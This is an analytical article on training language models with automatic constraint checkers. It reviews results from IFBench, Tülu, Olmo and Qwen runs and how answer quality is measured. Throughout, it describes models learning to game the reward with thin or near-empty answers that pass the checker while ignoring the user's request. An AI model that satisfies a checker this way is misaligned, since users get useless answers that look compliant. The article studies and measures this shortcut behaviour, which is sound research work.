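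Yoon and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty. But difficulty may not be the whole cause, because each added word also raises the risk of breaking most rules in the words group. The rule that demands ten palindromes would help to separate the two explanations, since it is hard but sets only a minimum. If risk per word drives the shortening, responses to that rule should not get shorter, and might turn into lists of palindromes instead. Testing this requires results for that rule alone, not group averages. Some of the fall in quality could also come from the constraints, because even the best possible answer in prime-length words will read badly.

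Responses shortened across all of IFBench, not just in one group. The average response of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 485 tokens to 152 after training, while its pass rate rose from 22.22% to 41.44%. If passing depended only on length, as the toy formula assumes, the pass rate would have risen to about 62%. The smaller rise is unsurprising, since the benchmark contains many minimums and layout rules that a shorter answer does not help satisfy.

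### What a stronger KL penalty buys

Clipping limits how much a model can change in one update, but small changes add up. Even if each update makes a token at most 20% more likely, the token can become ten times as likely in 13 updates, and Pyatkin and colleagues trained for about 2,000 steps.

The KL penalty is the more serious objection to the argument because it limits the total distance from the reference policy. Published recipes have used it sparingly. Guo and colleagues set its coefficient, beta, to 0 by default, and the 0.001 in Yoon and colleagues' main runs is too small to matter much. An obvious fix would be to raise beta.

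Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, training it on the constraint reward at seven values of beta from 0 to 0.05. Higher values reduced the loss of quality but gave up the gains in pass rate:

| Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench | Pass rate | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 22.22% | 3.98 |
| Beta = 0.001 | 41.44% | 2.16 |
| Beta = 0.05 | 23.00% | 3.98 |

At 0.05, quality is back at its original level, but only 0.78 of the 19.22 points gained at 0.001 remain. That is about two more passes on a benchmark of 300 prompts, so the model has learned almost nothing from the constraint training. The sweep covers one small model, and a larger one might do better at the intermediate values.

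Guo and colleagues tested the KL penalty in a different setup, using prompts designed to tempt a model into a shortcut and counting how often it took one. Without their separate check on the user's intent, the shortcut rate stayed high even with the penalty. Their KL ablation used a beta of 0.005, a tenth of the highest value in the other sweep. The two results are compatible, since a mild penalty can leave the shortcuts in place while a strong one removes the learning along with them. The comparison is loose because the effect of a given beta also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

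Adjusting beta doesn't solve the problem because the penalty measures the size of a change, not whether it is useful. In the musical example, the model has to learn to begin with "!?!?". Suppose the reference policy gives that token a 1% probability and training raises it to 90%. With the estimate from *DeepSeekMath*, q is 1/90 and the divergence at that token is about 3.51. Now suppose the model also learns to stop after one word, and the probability of stopping there rises from 1% to 90%. The divergence at that token is again about 3.51. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.18 for each change, even though the user wants only the first.

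A full answer in prime-length words may even depart more from ordinary wording in total than a one-word answer, because it departs repeatedly while the one-word answer needs only one or two large departures.

There is a theoretical case for the penalty, and it deserves an answer. For the objective reward − beta × KL, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / beta). All passing responses have the same reward, so their probabilities relative to each other would stay as they were before training. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are bare, and keep the pass rates of 30% and 95%. With a small beta, nearly every output of the ideal policy would pass, and the share of bare answers among them would be

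(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 3%

The other 97% would be full answers that meet the constraint, which is what the developer wants, so even a weak penalty is enough in principle.

Actual training doesn't seem to get close to that policy. To reach it, the model would have to learn which full answers pass, a skill it lacks at the start. With a limited number of samples to learn from, it can raise the reward much sooner by adopting a general habit of writing less. The fall from 485 tokens to 152 at a beta of 0.001 looks like a result of that habit, though nobody has shown that the habit explains the whole gap between the ideal policy and the trained one.

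### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before quality drops, or save checkpoints and release the best one. Guo and colleagues describe stopping when general capabilities start to decline as an existing remedy, but they object that it trades instruction following against general performance and does not address the cause.

Stopping early works well only if the model learns to meet constraints properly before it learns the shortcuts. The update doesn't guarantee that order, because the same advantage strengthens both behaviours. Goldstein and colleagues saw responses with little more than the required words after 180 steps, so the useful period can be short. If the model learns both behaviours at the same time, stopping earlier limits both, much as raising beta does.

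The developer also needs a measure that shows the damage, and scores on mathematics or general knowledge may not. After constraint training, Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model scored 83.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, down from 84.3. A developer watching only that score would probably have let the run continue. But the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to open-ended requests with those of another model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

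Choosing the checkpoint with the best constraint score would be even worse. In Guo and colleagues' ablation, the model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval but had a high rate of shortcuts, so selecting by IFEval score could pick the model the developer was trying to avoid. A judge's rating of response quality is a better stopping signal, but it doesn't change the reward, so the developer can still only choose among models that the constraint reward has produced.

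### When the pressure disappears

The argument does not apply to every constraint. If each word carries a 0.01% risk of breaking a ban on exclamation marks, a 200-word answer passes 98% of the time and a 20-word answer 99.8% of the time. In about 85% of groups of eight 200-word answers, every answer would pass and the update would be zero. Training only on constraints like this would put little pressure on a model to write less.

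Easy constraints offer less protection in a mixed training set, because a model can carry a habit learned on hard prompts over to easy ones. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on test prompts where the model had passed both before and after training, compared with 2.05 points on prompts that went from a failure to a pass. The untrained model may have met some hard constraints by luck, so the first figure does not isolate the effect on easy constraints. The "config" response fits the pattern, since the untrained model's explanation had already passed.

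A pass-or-fail reward is also less likely to favour thin answers when the constraint itself requires content. For example, one of IFBench's self-contained prompts calls for a list of the European capitals north of 45 degrees, sorted by latitude. If the checker compares the response with the correct list, an empty answer fails, and the quickest way to pass is to give that list. But the developer must know the answer in advance to write such a check, and rarely does when a program attaches constraints to thousands of arbitrary requests.

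A language model can judge content without a stored answer. Guo and colleagues combined their checkers with judged criteria such as writing style and coherence. When they removed those criteria, the rate of shortcuts rose only slightly, which suggests that such criteria are not enough to prevent shortcuts if they don't cover the request itself.

The third exception arises when the model samples no thin answers. GRPO can only strengthen responses that appear in a group, so if all eight are full answers, the update teaches the model to meet the constraint with full answers. A strong model that almost never writes a bare answer could keep learning this way for some time.

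But rare responses do turn up in a long training run. Yoon and colleagues sampled eight responses for each of 95,373 prompts, or about 763,000 per pass through the data, and trained most of their models for four passes. If one response in 1,000 were bare, the first pass alone would contain about 760 of them. The model can also drift toward bare answers even if it samples none at the start, because a slightly shorter answer is already slightly more likely to pass under many constraints.

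The choice of training prompts also matters. Guo and colleagues used a difficulty filter that removes easy instructions, where a full answer risks the least reward, and keeps harder ones, where a thin answer could have a large advantage. They also tested training without the filter, but they reported IFEval and general scores and not the rate of shortcuts, so it is unclear whether the filter makes shortcuts more common.

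## How to tell a loss of quality from the cost of the constraint

Suppose a judge gives an ordinary tiramisu recipe 9 out of 10, the 31-word recipe with no repeated word 6, and the single word "Tiramisu" 1. (These ratings are invented.) A model that answers "Tiramisu" scores eight points below the ordinary recipe, and that loss has two parts:

(ordinary answer − best passing answer) + (best passing answer − actual answer)

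(9 − 6) + (6 − 1) = 8

Any model that obeys the constraint loses the three points in the first bracket. The loss of the five points in the second is avoidable, and a shortcut shows up there.

The pass rate can't separate a loss of quality from the effect of the constraint, or measure either one, because both the 31-word recipe and the single word pass. A judge who sees only the request gives a rating that combines the two, and marks the 31-word recipe down for being short even though the user's own rule caused that. Separating them would require the rating of the best passing answer, which nobody knows for most prompts. Researchers therefore look for comparisons in which the constraint lowers the ratings on both sides by the same amount.

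### Rating a response with the constraint removed

Pyatkin and colleagues introduced the usual method for constraint training, and Yoon and colleagues adopted it:

1. Give the model the full prompt, with request and constraint together, and collect its response.
2. Run the checker and record a pass or a failure.
3. Remove the constraint from the prompt.
4. Show a judge the bare request and the response, and ask for a whole number from 1 to 10.
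5. Average the ratings over all prompts and set the result beside the pass rate.

Pyatkin and colleagues found that, on both IFEval and IFBench, GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to the model from before constraint training, although the trained model passed more checks. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge their trained models and ran each evaluation three times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

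Removing the constraint doesn't work for every prompt. In IFBench's "custom" group, the prompts make no sense without it. In the copying group, following the constraint means leaving the request unanswered, so a model that learns to do so will lower its average quality score without taking a shortcut. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 58 constraint types are in the copying group. If the prompts were spread evenly over the types, a four-point drop on every copying prompt would lower the average by about 0.2 points.

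Averaging also hides which responses got which ratings. A pass rate of 50% and an average rating of 5 could mean that every response scored 5, or that the passing responses all scored 1 and the failing ones all scored 9. Splitting the ratings by the checker's result shows whether the passing responses are worse.

The averages allow a rough test of whether the constraints alone could explain the whole loss of quality. Qwen3-1.7B gained 19.22 percentage points in pass rate and lost 1.82 points in quality. If quality fell only in responses that newly met their constraints, those responses would have to lose an average of 1.82 / 0.1922, or about 9.5 points, but a rating on the scale from 1 to 10 can fall by at most nine. The test is loose because some prompts also went from a pass to a failure, so there were more new passes than the net gain suggests, and because failed attempts to obey a constraint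 can also lower quality. But the model's average rating started at 3.98, so a typical response had only about three points to lose.

### The judge's instructions

The prompt in step 4 is an odd choice for rating an answer to the request alone, because the judge has to rate conformity to a constraint it can't see, which the researchers have already removed. Yoon and colleagues print the prompt in an appendix, and it is almost word for word the one that Pyatkin and colleagues used. The judge must first determine whether the response "meets the specified constraints", then give a score that reflects helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and "how well it conforms to the constraints".

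A judge might ignore those words. It might also treat part of the request as the constraint, which would do little harm, or guess the constraint from the response. If every sentence ends with an emoji, one judge could infer a rule and give credit for following it, while another could mark the emojis down as clutter. The musical example is somewhat reassuring here, because the definitions with "!?!?" in front of them scored 6, one point more than the untrained model's definitions without the markers.

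Comparing a model before and after training cancels out any effect that is the same for all responses, but not one that depends on how a response looks. The instruction on depth is the most likely source of the second kind of effect. Under that instruction, the judge looks for thorough coverage "with sufficient detail", but a user who sets a tight limit on repetition has already accepted some loss of detail. The judge gives a single score, so it's impossible to tell whether a low one reflects a lack of depth or a lack of any answer.

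*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a judge template that names one constraint, with instructions to isolate it from the "overall narrative quality" of the text and reason step by step before scoring. A quality prompt could do the reverse by instructing the judge to disregard unusual formatting or wording. Rating the same responses with both prompts would show how much the stray references to constraints matter, and would require few resources.

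### Length bias and AlpacaEval

Language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. Constraint training often makes responses shorter, so a judge with this bias would make the loss of quality look larger than it is.

The ratings from Yoon and colleagues suggest that length is not the main cause. In one experiment, they added a reward for predictable text, and the average response of Qwen3-1.7B grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. The judge's average rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. In the Python function example, a 42-word response was rated 7. The judge therefore does not reward length alone, but it may still prefer the longer of two sensible answers. Comparing ratings among responses of similar length would test for that.

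AlpacaEval 2 has the same weakness. Its score is the percentage of comparisons that a model wins, as decided by a judge. Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version in 2024 to correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Without this correction, some of the Tülu model's fall from 33.5 to 21.3 could reflect answers that were shorter but no less useful. A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse a losing answer is, because a slightly worse answer counts the same as an empty one.

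AlpacaEval is better than IFBench for separating a loss of quality from the effect of obeying a constraint, though, because its requests come without appended constraints. Obeying constraints therefore can't explain any of the fall. Something about the training made the model's ordinary answers less attractive to the judge. The model may have picked up a habit of writing thin answers, or it may have lost skill more generally.

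### Prompts that the model had already passed

Yoon and colleagues also grouped the test prompts by the checker's result before and after training, which brings the comparison much closer to the question. The last row of this table is an estimate from their other figures:

| Result before → after training | Expected change if only the constraint's price mattered | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
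| Failure → pass | A fall | −2.05 |
| Pass → pass | Little or none | −1.26 |
| Either → failure | No fall | Roughly −1.1 to −1.5 |

When a failure becomes a pass, the model has started to obey a constraint it previously broke, so some loss of quality is reasonable. The 2.05-point loss includes both this reasonable loss and any avoidable loss.

The constraint is a much weaker explanation for lower ratings on prompts where the responses passed both before and after training. The untrained model had already met the constraint, so its rating already reflects any quality lost by doing so. Its response is also the kind of evidence that the definition of a shortcut requires, because it passes the same checker and usually answers the request better. The best passing answer is still unknown, but it must be at least as good as the one the model gave before training. The average fall of 1.26 points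 therefore means that the trained models lost quality they could have kept while meeting the constraint.

The constraint itself could still explain part of that loss. The checker may have passed some of the earlier responses by mistake, for example because loose scoring removed a line that put the response over a word limit. If the trained model then kept to the limit, only its response was actually constrained, even though both were recorded as passes.

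A shorter answer may also be defensible because it passes more reliably. Suppose a 100-word answer to some prompt passes half the time and a 70-word answer passes nearly always. The untrained model wrote 100 words and happened to pass. A trained model that writes 70 words gives up some detail to pass more reliably, and some users would accept that trade. This doesn't justify the 42-word explanation of "config", which was well within the limit on repeated words, but it could account for part of the average.

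The average also doesn't show how many responses were shortcuts. Every response could have lost a little over a point, or a quarter of them could have lost five points each while the rest stayed the same. A general loss of skill would lower these ratings too. To check for that, one could give the trained model the same requests without the constraints. If its answers were still good, the loss would be specific to constrained prompts.

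The estimate in the table's last row comes from simple subtraction. Over the five model settings, the average rating fell by 1.55 points, and 44.93% of responses passed after training. At most 26.98% of prompts can belong to the pass-to-pass group, because that is the share the untrained models passed. With those limits, the passing responses account for between 0.71 and 0.92 points of the overall fall. The other 0.63 to 0.84 points must come from the 55.07% of responses that failed, which works out at 1.1 to 1.5 points each. (This assumes that the published group averages give each setting about the same weight as the overall average does.)

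So the trained models seem to have lost quality even in responses that failed the check. Some of those responses may have been worse because they came close to passing or met one of two constraints. The pattern also fits a general tendency to write less.

If the avoidable loss were the same 1.26 points in both passing groups, the unavoidable loss would be the remaining 0.79 of the 2.05 points. It may be lower, judging by the models that Yoon and colleagues trained with their modified reward. Their ratings fell by only 0.28 points where a failure became a pass, and rose by 0.01 where the model passed both times. But those models passed fewer prompts overall, so their new passes probably include fewer of the constraints that are hard to obey without losing quality. An unavoidable loss of less than one point seems plausible for the average IFBench constraint that these small models learned to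 meet, with wide variation between constraints.

A more direct way to estimate how good a response can be under the constraint is to sample 100 responses to each prompt from the untrained model, discard the failures, and take the highest rating among the rest. In IFBench's "words" group, where the untrained Tülu model passed 7% of the time, this would leave about seven responses per prompt on average, and none for some prompts. For the other prompts, the highest rating is a lower bound on the best quality the constraint allows.

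### Frontier models with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues also tested frontier models as released. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following only by IFBench pass rate, so a shortcut raises a model's score there as much as a good answer does.

For this test, they had three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate each response and averaged the ratings. Using judges from three developers dilutes any bias one judge has toward its own developer's models. Models with higher pass rates tended to have lower response quality.

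To test whether the models with high pass rates are simply worse at answering questions, the team gave models the same requests without the constraints. All the models in this comparison got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and the largest falls were among the models with the highest pass rates. So a general inability to answer the requests doesn't explain the pattern.

Obeying a constraint can lower a model's average rating even if the model never takes a shortcut. Suppose two models take no shortcuts, and their answers score 9 when they ignore the constraint and 7, the best possible rating under the constraint, when they obey it. One model obeys on 40% of prompts and averages 8.2. The other obeys on 80% and averages 7.4. The second model has the lower rating and the larger fall only because it obeys more often.

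DeepSeek V4 Pro's fall from 9.33 to 2.00, with the answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4", is harder to attribute to the constraint itself, because a rule about five numbers barely limits what an explanation can say. The example shows that a frontier model can take a shortcut on an IFBench prompt, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens because the researchers picked it as an illustration.

A correlation across models also can't show that training on a constraint reward caused the pattern. The models differ in size, data, developer and default style, and outsiders rarely know all the rewards used to train them. Yoon and colleagues observe that models whose developers describe reinforcement learning for instruction following tend to combine high pass rates with low quality. But those developers made many other choices, so only comparing one model before and after training on the reward can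 isolate its effect.

The frontier data could still support a narrower comparison, between two models' ratings on only the prompts where both pass the check. Both responses then include any loss of quality that meeting the constraint makes unavoidable, so a difference between their ratings has to come from something else. This would be the cross-model version of the pass-to-pass comparison.

### Benchmarks that score the task and the constraint

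Some benchmarks don't judge quality. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MOSAIC, which combines short writing tasks, such as a marketing email for a credit card, with up to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. They note that a model can be "accurate but non-compliant, or compliant but inaccurate", and they aim to measure compliance alone. Programs check the constraints on format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judges the other constraints one at a time.

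This helps show which rules a model breaks, but it is much less useful for finding shortcuts because MOSAIC has no separate score for how effective the email is. Goldstein and colleagues criticise it for not testing whether required content is present. That is slightly harsh, because one constraint requires the text to address the audience's main question and another requires product features to be correct. But all seven models tested satisfied the rule about the audience's question at least 99% of the time, so that rule barely distinguishes between them.

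*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and combines everything into one verdict. Experts wrote the prompts and broke each one down into as many as 20 criteria. A judge, o3-mini, checks each criterion separately, and a response succeeds only if it meets all of them. A response containing only a required keyword would usually fail, as long as at least one criterion concerns the content the user wanted. The benchmark is weaker on correctness, because the team avoided prompts that overlap with other skills such as factual accuracy. When a response fails, the headline score doesn't show whether the problem was the answer or its form.

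Goldstein and colleagues also use a single total in their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, but they give partial credit. Following the document's outline earns 10% of the score, and meeting the requirements for the text in each section earns the other 90%. They write that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content scores close to zero. That depends on what counts as formatting. In their sample task, one section has to discuss the history of the ice hockey world championships, discuss their significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Meaningless German text that used "tournament" three times would meet two of those four requirements.

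Scoring format and quality separately on the same prompts is more informative than using a single score. ComplexBench, an older benchmark of human-written instructions, has separate scores for format and "utility" (usefulness and factual accuracy). Yoon and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 8B model on it before and after training on the constraint reward. The format score rose from 51.43 to 55.35, while utility fell from 58.89 to 49.99. A combined score would have mixed the modest gain with the larger loss, and a compliance score alone would have shown only the gain.

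### How reliable the judges are

All of these quality measures depend on a language model's verdict. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges against human annotations of whether responses met each of their constraints. The benchmark has 842 instructions, each with about seven responses from a single model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

One measure was the Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking of the responses and the human ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609, while a separate group of human annotators scored 0.755. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that about 80% and 88% of pairs were ordered correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.395, and no dedicated reward model scored above 0.2.

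The judges were much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at detecting that it broke one. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 for constraints met and 0.681 for constraints broken. Judges also did worse when they compared whole responses without a checklist, which is closer to giving a 1 to 10 rating. Better responses were also harder to rank.

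Other comparisons of judges with people give similar results. Purpura and colleagues found that their judge agreed with two experts at 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.94. The judge in LIFT-Bench scored 0.73 against human annotations on a combined measure like the one above.

None of this measures how well a judge rates an answer when it can't see the constraint. Wen and colleagues removed pairs of responses that differed a lot in writing quality, because they wanted to test constraint following alone. Yoon and colleagues' ratings also come from newer models than Gemini 3 Pro. Telling "config" from a three-sentence explanation is probably far easier than ranking seven similar attempts by the same model.

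Random rating errors matter little for the main comparison. Suppose each rating is off by about two points in either direction. The untrained models passed about 80 of IFBench's 300 prompts on average. If a model still passed all of those after training, the average change in rating would have an error of roughly 0.3 points. The fall of 1.26 points is about four times that, before counting the repeated runs and the other four model settings.

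A shared bias is more worrying because adding prompts doesn't average it out. If GPT-5.6 Sol scores terse answers lower than users would, it will overstate the loss in every trained model. Ratings of a few hundred responses by people who see the constraint and know what the user wanted would show how large that error is. Until then, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points between two training methods is too small to show which one gives users better answers.

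## What open training recipes have reported

Developers of open models have published results from training on constraint checks since November 2024. The reported quality loss ranges from none to more than a third of a model's chat score. The training runs differ in how much they changed the model and which other tasks they included, and the developers measured quality in different ways.

### Tülu 3: a small gain under a strong KL penalty

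Ai2 trained its Tülu 3 models on constraint checks and mathematics problems in the same runs. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.5 to 34.5. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on IFEval and 0.2 on AlpacaEval 2. Both models improved only slightly at following constraints, and neither lost quality as measured by AlpacaEval 2.

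Ai2 limited how far this training could change the model. The team tried values of the penalty coefficient beta from 0.01 to 0.15 and settled on 0.05 for the 8B model. A pass earned a reward of 10, so the penalty was roughly five times as strong relative to the reward as in Yoon and colleagues' main runs. The 8B run was also short, with about 100,000 sampled responses, compared with about 3 million in most of Yoon and colleagues' runs. Ai2 tested the model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best combined performance on mathematics and IFEval.

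Runs held less closely to the reference policy turned out worse. Some 8B models reached 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests. In an appendix, Ai2, which introduced this kind of training, printed meaningless responses to constraint prompts from runs that had moved far from the reference policy, including one with a beta of 0.01. These examples don't show how much quality falls on average. Ai2 also plotted average scores falling as a model moved away from the reference policy, but those runs trained on school mathematics, not constraints.

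### The same model trained on constraints alone

Pyatkin and colleagues started from the same 8B model, as it stood after DPO, and trained it only on constraints. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The table compares the result with the starting point and with the model that Ai2 released (MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge):

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU |
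|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
| Released model, trained on mathematics and constraints | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| Trained on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 |

The paper's introduction uses the released model as the baseline, which makes the gains look slightly smaller. The DPO model is the right baseline because training started from it.

Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" scores on tests such as AlpacaEval 2, which understates a drop from 33.5 to 21.3, or 36%. The judge's preference for long answers probably isn't the main reason for the drop, because the 21.3 is presumably a length-controlled win rate. Ai2 had published the same 33.5 and 34.5 as length-controlled win rates.

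Scores on tests with short, fixed answers changed much less. MMLU fell by 2.3 points, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, rose by 0.2. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at writing open-ended answers. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's lower ratings of the trained model's responses on IFEval and IFBench.

In the same set of results, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored much lower, at 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, after constraint training. Pyatkin and colleagues had started this run from a base model, without SFT or DPO. They could not test the model before training because it lacked a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply. After training, it also scored low on GSM8K (15.3) and BBH (26.0). Constraint training evidently didn't teach this model to be a good chatbot, but without an earlier score to compare, the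 1.1 is not evidence that training destroyed an ability the model had.

The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model would have been a better comparison. Its IFBench score rose from 31.3 to 45.9, and that of an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, from an earlier Ai2 family, rose from 16.7 to 44.6. Pyatkin and colleagues report only pass rates for these two models, so the Tülu model is the only one in the paper with chat scores from before and after training.

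They also measured only pass rates in most of their experiments on the recipe itself. For example, training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave higher pass rates than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. More constraints per prompt could make full answers fail more often, which would push the model towards thin ones, but they could also block some shortcuts. Quality ratings for the same runs would show which effect is larger.

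Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checkers without reinforcement learning. They sampled responses from five existing models, paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one, and trained on these pairs with DPO. From the same starting model and prompts, DPO scored 79.67 on IFEval and GRPO scored 89.65. On IFBench the scores were closer, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO. It would be interesting to repeat this comparison with quality ratings, because a model trained with DPO learns from responses that other chat models wrote and would see a bare list of keywords only if one of them had produced it, while a model trained with GRPO can discover that kind of response itself.

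### Olmo 3: constraints among other tasks

Ai2 trained Olmo 3, which it documented in December 2025, with reinforcement learning on constraints, mathematics, code and general requests. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, which describes another open recipe with the same rule, Olmo 3's training gives a response partial credit for the fraction of constraints it satisfies.

Ai2 published scores for its Think models, which reason before they answer, at several stages of training:

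| Olmo 3 Think | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, after DPO | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B, after 2,300 steps | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7B, after DPO | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 41.6 | 52.1 |

The 32B model lost 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning and another 5.1 when Ai2 continued the run. Its final score of 69.1 equals its score after SFT, so the training erased the entire gain from DPO on this benchmark. Ai2 noted the later drop as an exception, since most other benchmarks improved or stayed about the same.

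The 7B model did not get worse on AlpacaEval. Ai2 measured a rise of 1.5 points, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* gives a rise from 45.2 to 51.4 in separate tests of the same two checkpoints. Ai2's scores typically varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs, so its 1.5-point rise could be noise. The two teams' scores for the model after DPO also differ by more than five points, which is a reason not to compare AlpacaEval scores from different laboratories.

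Yoon and colleagues later tested the Olmo 3 family on IFBench and had judges rate the responses. They compared three pairs of checkpoints, each taken from one model after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint had a higher pass rate but lower response quality.

This finding can be true even where AlpacaEval 2 scores went up. AlpacaEval's requests have no appended constraints, so a model could get better at answering them while losing more answer quality whenever a constraint is present. Such a model would have a narrower problem than the constraint-trained Tülu model, which also got worse on ordinary requests.

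The mixture of tasks makes it hard to tell what lowered quality in the three pairs. Rewards for mathematics and code may have made the models' prose terser, and rewards for general requests may have hidden part of the damage from the constraint reward. The DPO models had also already been trained on constraints, so each pair measures only what reinforcement learning added. For the Think models, Ai2 used checkers to select the constraint examples for SFT and included constraint prompts in the DPO data.

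Training one of the DPO checkpoints twice, once with the constraint prompts and once without them, would separate these causes, but this would take a lot of compute for a 32B model. Training smaller models only on constraints would take less.

### Five reruns with only the constraint reward

In 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported training runs in five Qwen3 and Tülu 3 settings, each using eight H100 GPUs. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens per response without reasoning and 8,192 with it. Qwen3-4B with reasoning was trained for three passes through the data instead of four because of the cost.

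On average across the five settings, the IFBench pass rate rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every setting. Without the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B in its non-reasoning mode, average quality still fell from about 4.64 to 3.16.

These are large changes on a 10-point scale. For comparison, the judge gave 5 to the definitions of musical terms that left out the required markers and 2 to the two-sentence explanation of relativistic speed. The fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is about half the difference between those two scores.

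The Tülu run nearly replicates the earlier experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues. Both groups started from the same model and trained on constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, but they used different training software and different tests of quality. The earlier model lost 36% of its AlpacaEval 2 score, and the later one lost almost nine points of utility on ComplexBench. A bug in one codebase therefore probably doesn't explain the loss. The two papers share an author, Hamish Ivison, so the replication isn't fully independent.

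None of the reruns used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Repeating each evaluation measures the noise in sampling and judging but not the variation between training runs, and training the same setting again might produce a somewhat larger or smaller quality loss. The direction was the same in all five reruns, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

### Shrinking responses on IFTrain

Goldstein and colleagues collected 200 responses to held-out prompts every ten steps during their IFTrain run with Qwen2.5-7B. The median response fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. Scores from only before and after training don't show when a model starts to give thin answers.

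The mix of prompts can't explain this, because the model wrote much longer responses at the start. Some cuts may have been legitimate, since an 80-word explanation can be better than a 114-word one. But the median was 18 words, so half of the responses were about the length of a single sentence or shorter.

Goldstein and colleagues also counted responses with fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. These made up 28.5% of responses at step 180 and 38% at step 390. Because the reward was all-or-nothing, they all met every constraint.

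The paper doesn't discuss how many short responses failed, but the two sets of figures together give a minimum. At step 180, the median length was 28.5 words, so at least 100 of the 200 responses had fewer than 30 words. Only 57 were both that short and successful, so at least 43 were short and failed. The same calculation gives at least 24 at step 390.

Goldstein and colleagues describe the reward as saturated at 1.0 by step 180, but that can't mean nearly every response passed. Many short responses gained nothing from being short. This supports the idea that the model learned to write less in general, instead of taking the shortcut only where it works. It also fits the estimate, based on Yoon and colleagues' figures, that quality fell even in responses that failed their checks.

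On benchmarks, the changes were much less dramatic:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After 180 steps on IFTrain |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 0.324 | 0.316 |

Scores fell by only 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 points on ComplexBench. With AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts, chance alone could easily produce a 1.8-point difference. The benchmark results would be weak evidence of lost quality without the response lengths and the printed responses.

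The model's median response length fell by three quarters, but its scores on two tests of instruction following hardly changed. One possible reason is that the model wrote very short responses mainly to prompts that resembled its training data. AdvancedIF's hand-written prompts look different from a request with a randomly chosen rule at the end, so a test like it could miss most of the damage. The Tülu model's large AlpacaEval loss is evidence against this explanation, since it appeared on requests with no appended rule. The two experiments used different models and training lengths, so the habit may have spread to more kinds of prompts in one than in the other.

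The three groups combined their checkers differently, but all saw models sacrifice answer quality to meet constraints. A different formula for partial credit is therefore unlikely to prevent this, though it might change how quickly it happens.

### Models that improved on other tests

Constraint training sometimes improved scores rather than lowering them. Yoon and colleagues tested their five constraint-trained models on AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and FollowBench, which makes a request harder by adding constraints over five levels. These benchmarks give nine scores per model, and the trained models beat their starting points in 14 of the 45 comparisons.

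The table shows how unevenly those 14 wins are spread, along with two of the nine scores:

| Setting | AdvancedIF, all criteria met (%) | ComplexBench utility | Scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.08 → 12.44 | 51.09 → 40.93 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 23.88 → 23.63 | 54.86 → 50.91 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.85 → 29.02 | 60.31 → 52.64 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 41.13 → 44.61 | 63.27 → 62.60 | 6 of 9 |
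| Tülu 3 8B | 27.69 → 28.44 | 58.89 → 49.99 | 2 of 9 |

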